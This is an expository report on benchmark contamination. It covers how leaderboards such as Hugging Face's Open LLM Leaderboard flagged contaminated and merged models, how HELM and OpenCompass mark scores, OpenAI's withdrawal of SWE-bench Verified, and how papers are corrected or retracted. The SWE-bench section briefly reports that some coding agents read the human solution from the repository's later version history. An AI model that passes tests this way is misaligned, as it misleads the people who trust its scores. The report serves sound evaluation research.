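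Reminding reviewers did not clearly help either. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials with medical journals. Reviewers in the intervention groups got an email asking them to check for ten important items that authors often leave out. In 243 published reports of clinical trials, authors covered an average of 69.3% of the items when reviewers had the reminder and 66.6% when they did not. In 178 published plans for clinical trials, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. The margins of error include both no effect and gains of up to 8.0 points in the first trial and 6.3 in the second.

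A trained checker did make a difference in a much smaller trial. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) randomised 24 manuscripts at the journal *BMJ Open*. For 12 of them, a researcher who knew the reporting guidelines well used the authors' checklist to find the relevant passages, looked for eight core items and sent the authors specific requests, for example to name the exact method used to assign patients at random.

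After revision, these papers covered an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 in the control group. Adjusted for how complete the papers were at the start, the estimated benefit was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). The trial involved one journal and one checker, and the researchers had to estimate scores for six papers that the journal rejected before revision. The result still suggests that checklists may help when somebody uses them to check a paper, which the IICARus trial did not test.

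None of these trials concerned AI, and all of them measured how completely authors described their work. A contamination checklist would sometimes ask for facts that authors do not have, such as what a closed model was trained on. The one item that improved in IICARus covered practical details that researchers would normally know. Authors are more likely to know about web access or the choice of split than about a closed model's training data, so a checklist may be most likely to improve reporting of the first two.

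### Reviewer workload

The main practical objection is that reviewers already have too much to do. The pressure on them grew quickly within one year, according to figures in ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) and an earlier letter on the same site.

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Qualified reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
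| Qualified area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
| Submissions per reviewer | 1.2 | 1.6 | +32% |
| Submissions per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | +61% |

Giving every paper three reviews would have raised the average load from about 3.7 reviews per person to 4.8. ARR lowered its qualification threshold and assigned more work to people who had submitted several papers, acknowledging that this might reduce review quality.

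In September, the ACL approved a limit on the number of papers it reviews. From the October 2026 cycle, each submission must name a qualified person who will do reviewing work, and nobody can fill this role for more than two papers. Submissions without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. The limit should keep the reviewing load from growing indefinitely, but it is designed to match submissions to available reviewers and does not set aside time for new checks.

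Blanco and colleagues report that some journal editors fear reviewers who have to check reporting details will comment less on a paper's importance and novelty. In the trials by Speich and colleagues, the reminder added work without clearly improving the published papers.

Specialist checkers would avoid this problem but would need a lot of time. Blanco and colleagues' checker spent an average of 87 minutes on each paper. At that rate, checking all the submissions from May 2026 would take about 24,800 hours, and checking as many papers as EMNLP 2025 accepted would take about 4,700. A conference could reduce this further by checking only papers close to acceptance whose main conclusion depends on a benchmark score. Nobody has measured how long a contamination check takes, so the time per paper may differ.

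### Automated checks before review

Software could handle the checks that need no judgement. Jinnath and Zhao recommend disabling follow-up questions when an author answers "no" to the main question, and rejecting any "no" that has no justification. These changes would have prevented the contradictions and empty answers they found, and reviewers would have had no extra work.

Venues already automate some checks of this kind. For papers with new datasets, NeurIPS gives reviewers an automatic report on whether the links work and the required documentation is present. ACL Rolling Review plans to automate some formatting checks and has tried REVAS, a tool that comments on a reviewer's draft. In May 2026, REVAS checked for ten of the criticisms that ARR discourages, including demands for extra experiments and for comparisons with closed models. It takes only the review as input, so it cannot detect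 contamination that the reviewer missed in the paper.

Authors could enter each model, its version, the benchmark and the split into a similar tool for submissions. The tool could look up that model and benchmark in a registry, compare the benchmark's release date with the model's stated training cutoff, and search open web corpora for the test items. The conference would have to run it, because ARR forbids reviewers from giving submissions to outside services that may keep them, and the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets bans reviewers from using language models at all.

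Many registry searches would find no entry because the registries cover so few recent models, and authors or reviewers might mistake this for evidence that there was no contamination. A match in a web corpus could also be a false alarm, since the developer may never have trained on that text.

A flag from such a tool is therefore better used to send the authors a question before review begins than to desk-reject the paper. They could reply with a new test, a narrower claim or an explanation of why the flag is wrong. The reviewer would then have a specific statement to judge and would not have to start the investigation alone. This resembles the targeted requests that worked at *BMJ Open*, although no conference has yet tested the approach for contamination.

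## How leaderboards flag or remove contaminated results

Many benchmark scores never go through peer review. They appear on leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models by score. A leaderboard's staff can flag or hide a doubtful result without waiting for a conference or journal. The best-documented example is the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face started in 2023 for open-weight models. Anyone could submit a model. Hugging Face ran the benchmarks itself, so submitters couldn't invent a score, but their models might have learned the test questions in training.

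### How a flag worked

A user who suspected a model of contamination opened a public discussion on the leaderboard's page, with a title that began "[FLAG]" and gave the model's name and the reason. Staff read the evidence and sometimes tested the model. If they found the complaint justified, they added the model to a list in the leaderboard's code, next to a link to the discussion. The leaderboard then hid the model by default, though anyone could still download it from Hugging Face.

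Staff kept the list by hand. Nathan Habib's code change, *flag model*, adds one model and a link to discussion 503. Unlike the entries above it, the new entry has spaces around the slash in the model's name, which could stop software from matching the name to the model.

These flags were close to what Sainz and colleagues had wanted for papers, since each one pointed readers to the evidence. However, a flag applied to the whole model, so if a model had been trained on one benchmark's questions, the leaderboard also hid its scores on all the others, including any that were valid.

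Reporting a model was also harder than the procedure suggests. SimSim93 posted a complaint, *Report*, on a model's own page. Another user agreed there that the model deserved a flag but did not know how to request one, and staff sent them to the leaderboard. A user who had found the leaderboard complained that its discussions had no working search, so it was hard to check whether someone had already reported a model.

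### Why staff refused to automate it

In *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data*, CoreyMorris asked for a downloadable list of contaminated models that other projects could use to clean their own data. Staff pointed to the list in the code but ruled out flagging models automatically after a complaint, because people could then flag models for the wrong reasons, for example to remove a competitor's model from view. The risk was real because users adopted high-ranking models almost at once.

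Other users wanted a different kind of automation, in which software would test every new model and flag those with high contamination scores for a manual check. This would have been harder to abuse. Staff replied that testing all existing models would take a lot of computing power, because the leaderboard had not saved the probabilities the test needed. They also considered detecting contamination an open research problem.

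In one of the first large reports, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* (discussion 474), a user called HDiffusion listed ten models from the top 20 that seemed to descend from contaminated data. The list included SOLAR, made by the company Upstage, and a model built on SOLAR. It was corrected to clear both models because Upstage had trained on a version of the dataset from which the Allen Institute for AI had removed the benchmark's questions. A program that flagged every model whose description mentioned the original dataset could have made the same mistake.

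### How contamination spread through merged models

Discussion 474 concerned TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its questions had appeared in UltraFeedback and Nectar, two preference datasets. Such datasets contain prompts with several answers each, ranked from better to worse, and developers use them to train models to give the preferred kind of answer. A user had reported the problem with UltraFeedback in an earlier discussion, but developers kept using the data.

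The contamination then reached models whose makers had never touched either dataset. This happened through merging, which combines the weights (the learned numbers) of two or more models into a new one. Merging needs no training data and little computing power. The process went roughly like this:

1. A developer trained a model on preference data that included TruthfulQA questions.
2. The model's TruthfulQA score rose, and with it the model's average score and rank.
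3. Other users looked for good models to merge and chose from the top of the leaderboard.
4. The merged models inherited some of the inflated performance and ranked high themselves, so people merged them again.

In this way, the leaderboard helped select contaminated models as the parents of new ones. One user described merges of merges involving eight or more models. Some developers learned of the problem only afterwards. One asked staff to stop evaluating a new model after finding that one of its two parents had been flagged.

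Staff member SaylorTwift tested the reported models with an unfinished detection tool and found them contaminated on at least TruthfulQA. Staff flagged them and decided to hide flagged models by default. The "[FLAG]" titles also came out of this discussion. Users had started adding other suspected models to the same long thread, and staff asked for a separate discussion for each case so that the links would lead to the right evidence.

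Some users objected that the flagged models were the best they had tried for conversation and storytelling. Staff answered that contamination might not matter for those uses. It mattered to people who relied on the scores to compare models or judge an ability such as mathematics. A flag meant only that the scores were probably too high, not that the model was bad or its maker had cheated.

### Descendants that outlived their source

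The same discussion included complaints about Marcoroni-7B-v3, which scored about five points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it was based on. One user called such a gain impossible without contamination, a claim that overstates the evidence. The model disappeared from Hugging Face before staff settled the matter. It was never flagged, because staff did not normally flag deleted models, which no longer appeared on the leaderboard.

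Its descendants stayed on the leaderboard. In discussion 544, rishiraj, in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, pointed out that people had used Marcoroni in many further merges before it was removed. Another user traced one line of descent:

- Marcoroni-7B-v3 went into a merge called Marcoro14-7B-slerp.
- The company Argilla published a modified version of that merge.
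- Argilla's version went into Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B, which were among the most popular models of their size.

Marcoroni was not flagged, so a developer who looked it up on the list would have found no warning. A registry meant to protect later users should therefore keep entries for models that no longer exist, because their weights may survive in other models.

But the evidence against Marcoroni was never conclusive. HDiffusion warned rishiraj to be careful with accusations, because staff had flagged a later version of one of Marcoroni's ancestors but not the version Marcoroni was built on. The essay was corrected. Its argument about descendants applies to any contaminated model, whether or not Marcoroni was one.

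The maker of the Beagle models, mlabonne, said that all the affected models should be flagged, "including mine of course", and began rebuilding from cleaner parent models. The developer fblgit, whose model had been flagged, disagreed and compared the flagging to a witch hunt. Fblgit argued that consistent flagging would have meant marking all of the top 50 models, whose gains on other tests were real, and that it would be better to replace GSM8K, the benchmark at issue, and retest every model.

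Although fblgit had an interest in the outcome, the argument has some merit. A flag helps readers when most of the remaining models are sound. In a separate report, MichaelKarpe's *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, every 7-billion-parameter model ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated, and NeuralBeagle14-7B was also under suspicion. Hiding the flagged models would then have removed the top of the ranking without making the next models trustworthy.

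MichaelKarpe had relied on what the developers disclosed. The makers of Turdus described the model as "less contaminated", and other developers named Turdus or its relative Garrulus as a parent of their merges. SaylorTwift flagged the models in the report without mentioning any new tests. Having a contaminated parent is good evidence that a model inherited some contamination, but it doesn't show how much. Merging with clean models may dilute the effect, and only a test of the merged model could measure what remains.

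Staff thought the underlying problem was missing information. They had begun to require a description and a licence for each submission, but had no good way to make developers declare a model's parents or training data. With that information, they could have tested a few popular parent models and traced the result to all the models derived from them. Instead, they had to check each report individually, which took time from their other work on the leaderboard. One user said that two days had passed with no action on Turdus, and could not report every affected model because Hugging Face limited new accounts to one post a day.

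### A flag that the developer accepted

In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's benchmarks with a new set. According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, the company chose tests meant to be harder to game, and some models moved by as many as 59 places. Contamination of the old tests may explain part of this movement, but the new tests were also more difficult and measured different abilities.

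The first flag on the new version seems to have come from fblgit, the developer who had complained of a witch hunt. In discussion 1022, fblgit, in *FLAG*, reported that Homer-v0.5, a model by a developer called newsbang, had improved by about 30% on the mathematics benchmark MATH while getting worse at everything else. The report included the results of a test that checks how well a model predicts short runs of text from the benchmark:

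| Model | MATH test split | MATH training split |
|---|---|---|
| Homer-v0.5 | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a related model by Alibaba | 37.5 | 46.4 |
| UNA-cybertron-v4, fblgit's own model | 37.4 | 46.1 |

One developer was accusing another and offering their own model as the clean comparison, as staff had worried would happen. The figures were also weak evidence, because Homer's result on the test split was only 1.2 points above Qwen's, with no margin of error reported.

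Staff asked how to reproduce the test and gave newsbang a week to respond. The developer then searched Homer's training data and found problems in OpenMathInstruct-2, a public dataset from Nvidia, that closely resembled MATH test questions. In one pair, the task was to rewrite a quadratic expression and find the same quantity, but the expression was 3x² + 4x + 5 in the dataset and −2x² + 4x + 5 in the test. In another pair, only one number and a few words differed. The developer estimated that there could be hundreds or thousands of such pairs, promised to clean the data and accepted the flag. Staff added the flag with a link to the discussion.

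It is less clear whether the model learned any answers. The answer to the first problem is 11/3 in the dataset and 7 in the test, so a model that memorised the dataset's answer would get the test question wrong. The model may still have improved by training on nearly identical problems that use the same method. Such pairs could also arise if someone created variations of problems in MATH's training split, which contains problems of the same types. The case therefore shows exposure to closely related material, but nobody measured how much of Homer's improvement came from it.

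The procedure worked better here than in the earlier disputes because staff examined a specific claim and the accused developer could look at the training data. Neither would have been possible if a complaint had triggered the flag automatically. But the flag covered only the model. When fblgit asked about the dataset, staff suggested raising the issue with Nvidia. Users in discussions 474 and 544 had also asked for warnings on contaminated datasets. Such warnings would reach developers before they train a model, earlier than a leaderboard flag can.

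### After the leaderboard closed

Hugging Face staff had hoped to add more reliable contamination detection in a third version of the leaderboard. On its *OpenEvals* page, the company's evaluation team now lists the project as archived after more than 11,000 model evaluations. The team does not state there what happened to the flags.

Several of the discussions are still online, so a reader who knows about a case can find the evidence. However, the warnings depended on the leaderboard's display, which hid flagged models and linked to the reasons. Someone who copies an old score into a paper or another table may not copy the warning. CoreyMorris had suggested a separate dataset of flags, which would have been easier to preserve and to combine with the scores elsewhere.

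### Marking individual scores

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) records contamination for each combination of model and benchmark. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced its HELM evaluation suite, distinguishes strong from weak contamination and tracks the evidence on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Code Structure*, a guide for contributors, CRFM asks people who add a benchmark to list the models trained on that benchmark in a contamination file.

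With a record like this, a leaderboard's maintainers can question one score without questioning the model's others. The record still depends on contributors knowing what each model was trained on. The instruction also applies when someone adds a benchmark, but a model released a year later could be trained on that benchmark, so somebody would have to update the file whenever new evidence appeared.

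The evaluation toolkit OpenCompass divides results more finely, by test item. For C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese examination questions, it can report separate scores for clean items, items with only the question contaminated, and items with both question and answer contaminated. Its developers take similar scores across the three groups as a sign of light contamination. Readers can use the score on the clean items, so a leaderboard does not have to hide or discard the result. As with OpenAI's comparisons for GPT-4, though, a gap between the scores is only a rough guide to inflation.

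### RamanBench's separate leaderboard

RamanBench is a benchmark for models that analyse Raman spectra, measurements of scattered light that reveal what a material is made of. *RamanBench* (Koddenbrock, Lange and colleagues, 2026) set out rules for doubtful results before any had appeared. Developers must submit public code, model weights or an open interface, and the maintainers run every accepted model on their own hardware. If a result is unusually good or bad, they inspect the code or weights by hand. If they confirm an irregularity, they flag the model on a separate leaderboard.

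The separate board keeps the doubtful result visible without affecting the main ranking. The trigger is also harder for a competitor to abuse than a public complaint, because it depends on the result itself. However, the rules do not define how unusual a score has to be or give the developer a way to reply. The trigger would probably miss a slightly inflated score, and a real breakthrough would also lead to an inspection.

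Koddenbrock and colleagues consider contamination of RamanBench unlikely so far, because the models they tested were trained on synthetic or general-purpose data and the spectra are highly specialised. They expect contamination to become more likely now that the benchmark is public, and promise to add information about it to the leaderboard as it becomes available. They also plan to change the datasets and splits regularly and to keep the results of earlier versions accessible. The approach would not work for many of the best-known language models, since RamanBench excludes models available only through a closed interface.

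### When the benchmark itself is compromised: SWE-bench

All these methods rely on most of a leaderboard's scores being sound. That was not the case for SWE-bench Verified, where the same problem affected nearly every model. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem in one of 12 open-source software projects. A model receives the project's code from before the repair and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests.

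One weakness was that the test environment could contain the solution. Software projects store past changes in a version history, and if the model's copy includes changes made after the problem was reported, the model can look up the human programmer's solution. Users discovered from published transcripts that some agents could do this. The research group Epoch AI prevents it in its own evaluations by deleting all history later than the original report before each task and giving the model no network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

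This fix prevents run-time contamination in new runs, but it cannot correct old scores or remove solutions that a model learned in training. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers stop too. OpenAI had helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping the best 500.

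OpenAI gave two reasons. The first was that many of the remaining tests were faulty. The company had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers had reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One correct solution after another could fail because it did not use a particular function name.
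- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that the description had not asked for.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate. The 16% figure could still be too low because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

The second reason was contamination. OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software.

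OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to elicit what each model had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Claude, for example, quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.

GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so its questions might have revealed some of them. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases, and staff reviewed the published examples. The results are good evidence of exposure, though OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could reproduce from memory.

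The faulty tests made the contamination more harmful. A capable model can write a correct fix and still fail because it omits details the task never stated, which a model that has memorized the solution can reproduce. OpenAI found that exposed models were more likely to succeed but did not estimate by how much. If GPT-5.2 relied on memorization for all 31 of the almost impossible tasks it solved, memorization would have added about 6 percentage points to its score, as much as the best published score had risen over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

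Flagging individual models would not have solved the problem, because all three had been exposed to some of the tasks and the remaining differences between leading models were so small that unequal exposure could change their ranking. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning method also found contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

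OpenAI competes with the other companies whose models it tested, so it was not a neutral judge. But it also published evidence against its own model and stopped using a benchmark on which that model had done well. It could not withdraw the benchmark for everyone else, and Epoch AI still publishes SWE-bench Verified scores, with the word "Flawed" beside the benchmark's name. The label applies to every score, but does not specify whether the problem is faulty tests, contamination or both.

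Epoch AI also numbers the versions of its own evaluation method. After a major upgrade in February 2026, it retested key models, and its main graph now shows only results from the new version onwards. The upgrade was not a response to contamination, but a leaderboard could do the same after repairing a test environment, keeping the old scores available without showing them next to the new ones.

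## How published papers are corrected, marked or retracted

A published paper keeps its original text unless its authors or publisher amend it, whereas a leaderboard's maintainers can rerun a model and replace its score. Scientific journals have established procedures for amending papers. AI research mostly appears at conferences or as preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review). The procedures there are newer and deal mainly with misconduct, but contamination often involves no misconduct by the authors.

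### From correction to retraction

There are four main responses to a flawed paper, in order of severity:

1. *Correction*: the authors or publisher fix an error, and the conclusions stand.
2. *Published critique*: other researchers dispute the paper in a work of their own, and the paper itself does not change.
3. *Expression of concern*: the publisher warns readers that the paper may be unreliable.
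4. *Retraction*: the publisher tells readers not to rely on the findings, and normally keeps the paper online with a mark on it.

Many journals follow the advice of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) recommend retraction when a paper's content or data are so flawed that nobody can rely on its conclusions, whether the cause is misconduct or honest error. COPE states that the purpose is to correct the literature, not to punish authors. The previous version, *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), gave miscalculation and experimental error as examples of major errors. Testing a model already exposed to the answers would fit the description of experimental error.

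COPE issued separate guidance on expressions of concern in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, an editor should publish one when concerns are substantial and credible but there is too little information to choose between a correction and a retraction, or when an investigation will take several months. The editor may later correct the paper, retract it, or conclude that it needs no change. If nobody can resolve the concerns, the notice can stay permanently.

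Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises the criteria in an unofficial workflow. A correction is for a small error that does not affect the conclusions. An expression of concern can be appropriate when the data behind an article are no longer available. Editors may have to retract a systematic review or meta-analysis if its conclusions rely on work that has since been corrected or retracted. A survey that pools contaminated scores could therefore be retracted if the papers it relies on are corrected or retracted.

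The editor makes the final decision, unless they have a conflict of interest. COPE says that uncooperative authors or an unfinished university investigation should not delay a retraction, but it sets no deadline. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, whose investigations have led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that the guidance was too vague and that journals can take many months to publish a notice.

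COPE's 2025 guidelines have a new section on retracting papers in batches, aimed mainly at paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers). COPE suggests that editors offer a fresh review to authors who were not involved in the fraud. One contaminated model can also affect many papers, but they may use its scores for different purposes, so a similar review of each paper would make more sense than one decision for all of them.

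### The ACL's rules

The ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, needed a retraction policy by 2021, when its staff had processed a handful of retractions. In ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021), the Anthology's director proposed one that would publicise retractions "without unduly punishing authors for their honesty". The current rules, in *Requesting Corrections* (2025), provide for four actions:

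| Action | When it applies | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Erratum | A short note can clarify the error | The note, alongside the original paper |
| Revision | A corrected paper can replace the original | The new version, with a watermark and a summary of changes; the original stays online |
| Retraction | Serious errors drastically affect the findings and the authors cannot repair them | "RETRACTED" on every page, and the title and abstract struck through |
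| Removal | Serious ethical or legal problems, such as plagiarism | A notice in place of the paper |

Anyone requesting a revision has to supply the corrected PDF, so in practice the authors must make the correction. Retractions go through the Anthology's director and often involve the conference's chairs. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose policy the Anthology loosely follows, distinguishes six types of action. The Anthology has four, and none is an expression of concern, so a disputed paper has no standard mark to warn readers before a decision.

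*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) treats continued use of an evaluation known to be flawed, without acknowledging its limitations, as a possible breach of scientific integrity. Authors must also respond in good faith to reasonable concerns after publication, and correct or retract work with significant flaws. A breach usually leads to a public correction, and only rarely to retraction.

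An author who unknowingly tested a contaminated model in 2023 would not have broken the rule on flawed evaluations, but one who later ignored clear evidence of the contamination might have. The policy does not mention contamination by name, so the ethics committee would have to decide how strong the evidence must be before authors have a duty to respond.

A complaint goes through these steps, according to *Process for ACL Publication Ethics Review* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024):

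1. The complainant submits a form with the evidence, and the committee's chairs decide whether the case deserves an investigation.
2. The committee notifies the accused authors, who have two weeks to respond. If they do not, the case continues without their statement.
3. At least three members examine the evidence and reach a provisional decision within three weeks.
4. The authors have two more weeks to submit a rebuttal.
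5. The committee considers the rebuttal. If it recommends sanctions, the ACL's executive committee has two weeks to comment.
6. Either side can appeal to the executive committee, which may order a new investigation.

The stages with time limits add up to nine weeks. Possible sanctions include a compulsory revision with all changes marked, removal of the paper, and a ban of one to five years on submitting to ACL venues. The procedure suits an author who refuses to correct a known error, but would be heavy-handed for one who didn't know about the contamination.

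### NeurIPS, ICML and arXiv

The machine-learning conferences offer less. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) reserves the right to investigate breaches of its codes after publication and to revoke a paper's publication status. Under NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024), the programme chairs investigate and the board decides on sanctions, which can be appealed before they take effect. The policy defines falsification as intentional misrepresentation, which would not cover an honest mistake about a model's training data. In its 2025 guidance for authors, NeurIPS explains how to withdraw a paper during review but gives no procedure for correcting one after publication.

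Under NeurIPS rules, authors should stop using a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, except for audits or critical assessment. The creators of a badly contaminated benchmark could therefore discourage its use in future papers by withdrawing it, but this would not change papers that had already relied on it.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the largest machine-learning conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, generally lack ways to attach corrections and cannot force authors to withdraw a flawed paper. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication status for misconduct, so the second claim is too strong in that case. For honest errors, the decision to withdraw does appear to rest with the authors.

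On arXiv, the preprint server where most AI papers first appear, authors can post a corrected version at any time or withdraw the paper with an explanation. Earlier versions stay available. arXiv does not decide whether results are valid, as a journal editor would, so a preprint with a contaminated result stays the same unless its authors act.

### A paper with two claims

Suppose a paper compares two ways of prompting the same base model on a benchmark of 500 questions. Method A scores 78% and method B scores 74%. The authors claim that A beats B by four points, and that the model can do the task without training examples. After publication, somebody shows that the base model had been trained on the test questions and answers.

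The model had seen labelled examples of the task, which is enough to refute the claim about training examples. A good score on new questions would not change this, since the model could still have learned the task from the old ones. The authors would have to repeat the experiment with a model that had not seen any of the benchmark's labels.

The comparison might survive. Both methods use the same model, so it is tempting to assume that contamination raised both scores equally and left the difference intact. But one prompt may bring out memorised answers better than the other, for example because its wording is closer to the original benchmark. The relationship is:

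observed lead = true lead + (inflation of A − inflation of B)

The same published scores could come from either of these cases:

| | Inflation of A | Inflation of B | A without inflation | B without inflation | True lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal inflation | 10 points | 10 points | 68% | 64% | 4 points |
| Unequal inflation | 12 points | 6 points | 66% | 68% | −2 points |

Sainz and colleagues propose a rule under which exposure to the test labels invalidates the whole experiment. The rule is right about the published evidence, which is not enough to distinguish the two cases. A may still be better than B, and the authors can find out by testing both methods on new questions.

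A retest comparing the two methods would need many new questions. With 500 questions and scores similar to these, the margin of error on the difference is about five points either way if the two sets of answers are independent, so the retest could miss a real lead of four points. About 3,500 questions would reduce the margin to two points. Fewer may be enough if both methods answer the same questions and the authors compare the results question by question.

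The appropriate notice depends on what the authors can establish:

| Finding | "A beats B" | "No training examples" | Suitable notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model saw only the training split | Stands | Fails | Revision |
| The model saw the test split, and a retest is under way | In doubt | Fails | Expression of concern |
| A also leads on new questions | Stands, with new figures | Fails | Revision |
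| A has no lead in a large enough retest | Fails | Fails | Retraction |
| Nobody can run a retest because the model is no longer available | Unresolved | Fails | Permanent expression of concern |

The usual journal categories don't fit the paper in the middle row. An ordinary correction is meant for a small error, but this paper has lost one of its two main claims. Retraction would also withdraw a comparison that the authors have since confirmed. A revision like the Anthology's works better because the authors can replace the results, drop the failed claim and explain the changes. Retraction would be more appropriate if the paper had been mainly about doing the task without examples.

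The situation in the last row could be common for closed models, because companies stop offering old versions. An editor who waits for conclusive evidence might never get it, which is a reason to publish the expression of concern early.

### The CoNLL-2003 papers

Sainz and colleagues questioned four CoNLL-2003 papers, citing *CodeIE* as an ACL 2023 paper and the other three as preprints. It is unconfirmed whether any of the four has since received a correction or other notice.

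An erratum or revision to *CodeIE* would appear on its Anthology page. If the paper were retracted, its title would be struck through there. But publishing a critique does not trigger any of these actions. Someone has to submit a correction, contact the Anthology's director or file an ethics complaint. The three preprints' authors could have posted new versions without involving a publisher.

An expression of concern would fit *CodeIE* best. Sainz and colleagues say they have evidence of contamination for the models these papers tested, but the examples they printed do not show whether GPT-3 and Codex had seen the test split. Since the Anthology has no such notice, the closest substitute is an erratum stating that GPT-3 and Codex may have seen labelled examples from the dataset. The authors could publish one without accepting that their results were wrong.

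### Wu and colleagues' rebuttal

When no publisher acts, researchers usually dispute the old papers in a new one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) challenged a series of results on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good answers. In mathematics, software can check each final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

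Several papers had reported large gains for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models after training with little or no correct feedback. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics scores, while Meta's Llama models gained little. The training seemed to bring out reasoning ability that Qwen already had, but Wu and colleagues suspected that it brought out memorised answers.

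They first repeated the experiment on the competition problems in MATH-500 and again found that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did not help Llama. Part of the gain came from formatting. The Qwen model did much worse when the researchers put questions in the official chat format, which its initial training had not covered. Reinforcement learning mostly brought its score back to the level it had reached without that format.

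To look for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 60% of a problem and checked whether it could complete the rest exactly:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. This contrast is strong evidence that Qwen had been trained on much of MATH-500. The low figure for Minerva Math, an older benchmark, shows that exposure varied between tests and that a benchmark's age does not reliably predict it.

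The researchers then built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have memorised. Each problem combines integers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in up to 20 steps. Since exact answers often have many decimal places, the researchers gave partial credit for near misses:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

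Here, a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100 and the model answers 100.5, it loses 0.25 for the absolute error and 0.0025 for the relative error, so its reward is 0.7475.

For problems with five and with ten steps, the researchers trained on 700 examples and held back 300. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. When the rewards were reversed so that wrong answers scored best, performance collapsed.

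Wu and colleagues also explain how random rewards could bring out a memorised answer. The training method limits how far each token's probability can move in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 0.85 cannot reach its upper limit of 1.02, because no probability can exceed 1. The lower limit still pushes the probability back up when it falls too far. Over many updates, random rewards therefore tend to strengthen tokens that are already very likely. A token that starts at 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it gets no such systematic push.

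This mechanism would strengthen any answer the model was confident about, whether it had memorised the answer or worked it out. Shao and colleagues had offered another explanation, that training made Qwen use reasoning habits it already had, such as writing computer code. As evidence against this, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's answers changed much less during training on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation. The word overlap between answers before and after random-reward training, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.601 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation's arithmetic problems.

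The researchers conclude that their results rule out strong mathematical ability as the cause of the gains. The evidence for exposure is convincing, but this conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in problem type and reward scale as well as exposure. Testing on new competition problems of similar difficulty, with the same rewards, would better isolate the effect of exposure.

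Wu and colleagues also saw scores rise under random rewards, so their rebuttal does not dispute the original observation. It undermines the inference that the model had become better at reasoning. Revising the challenged papers to add new tests and narrow their conclusions would therefore be more appropriate than retracting them. Wu and colleagues did not ask for either, but recommended that future studies use uncontaminated benchmarks and more than one family of models. It is unconfirmed whether any of the challenged papers was revised in response.

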